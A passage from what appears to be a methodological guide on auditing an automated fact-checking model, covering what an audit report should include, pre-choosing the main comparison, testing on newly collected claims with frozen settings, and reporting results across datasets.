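The builder should also repeat the other checks, especially those that change a trained model's input, such as opposite claims, deleted evidence and swapped labels. Retraining the claim-only and evidence-only versions is useful only if the data have changed.

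### What to report

Someone else should be able to judge the repair from the report of the audit, which needs to contain:

- the search engine, the date of each search, the queries, and whether the model read snippets or full pages
- every filter, including the blocked sites and phrases and the rule for undated pages, with the number of results each one removed and the number of claims left without evidence
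- the result of each check before and after retraining, including checks that showed no improvement
- results by subset, at least for claims with and without leaked evidence and for each verdict, with the number of claims and the mix of labels in each
- the number of training runs, an interval for each important difference, and the counts of corrected and spoiled verdicts
- results on newly made claims

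The builder should choose the main comparison before seeing any results. With ten independent checks and no real effects, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 40 per cent.

For the test on new claims, the builder first freezes the model, the filters and any settings such as α. The system then collects claims as they appear, runs its searches the same day, and saves the results and its verdicts. Weeks later, the builder compares those verdicts with the fact-checkers' rulings. The saved evidence can't contain rulings published after the search. It may contain earlier fact-checks of the same rumour, which the builder should mark. Fact-checkers will never rule on many of the collected claims, so the builder should also report how many were left out.

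New claims from one source are still a narrow test. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises builders of practical systems not to test on FEVER alone, and results on other datasets can differ greatly. In the comparison by Usmanova and colleagues, the system that did best on expert-written biomedical claims had a macro-F1 of 0.700 on those claims and 0.315 on social media posts about the climate. If a fact-checker will receive both kinds of claim, its builder should collect new examples of each and report the scores separately.
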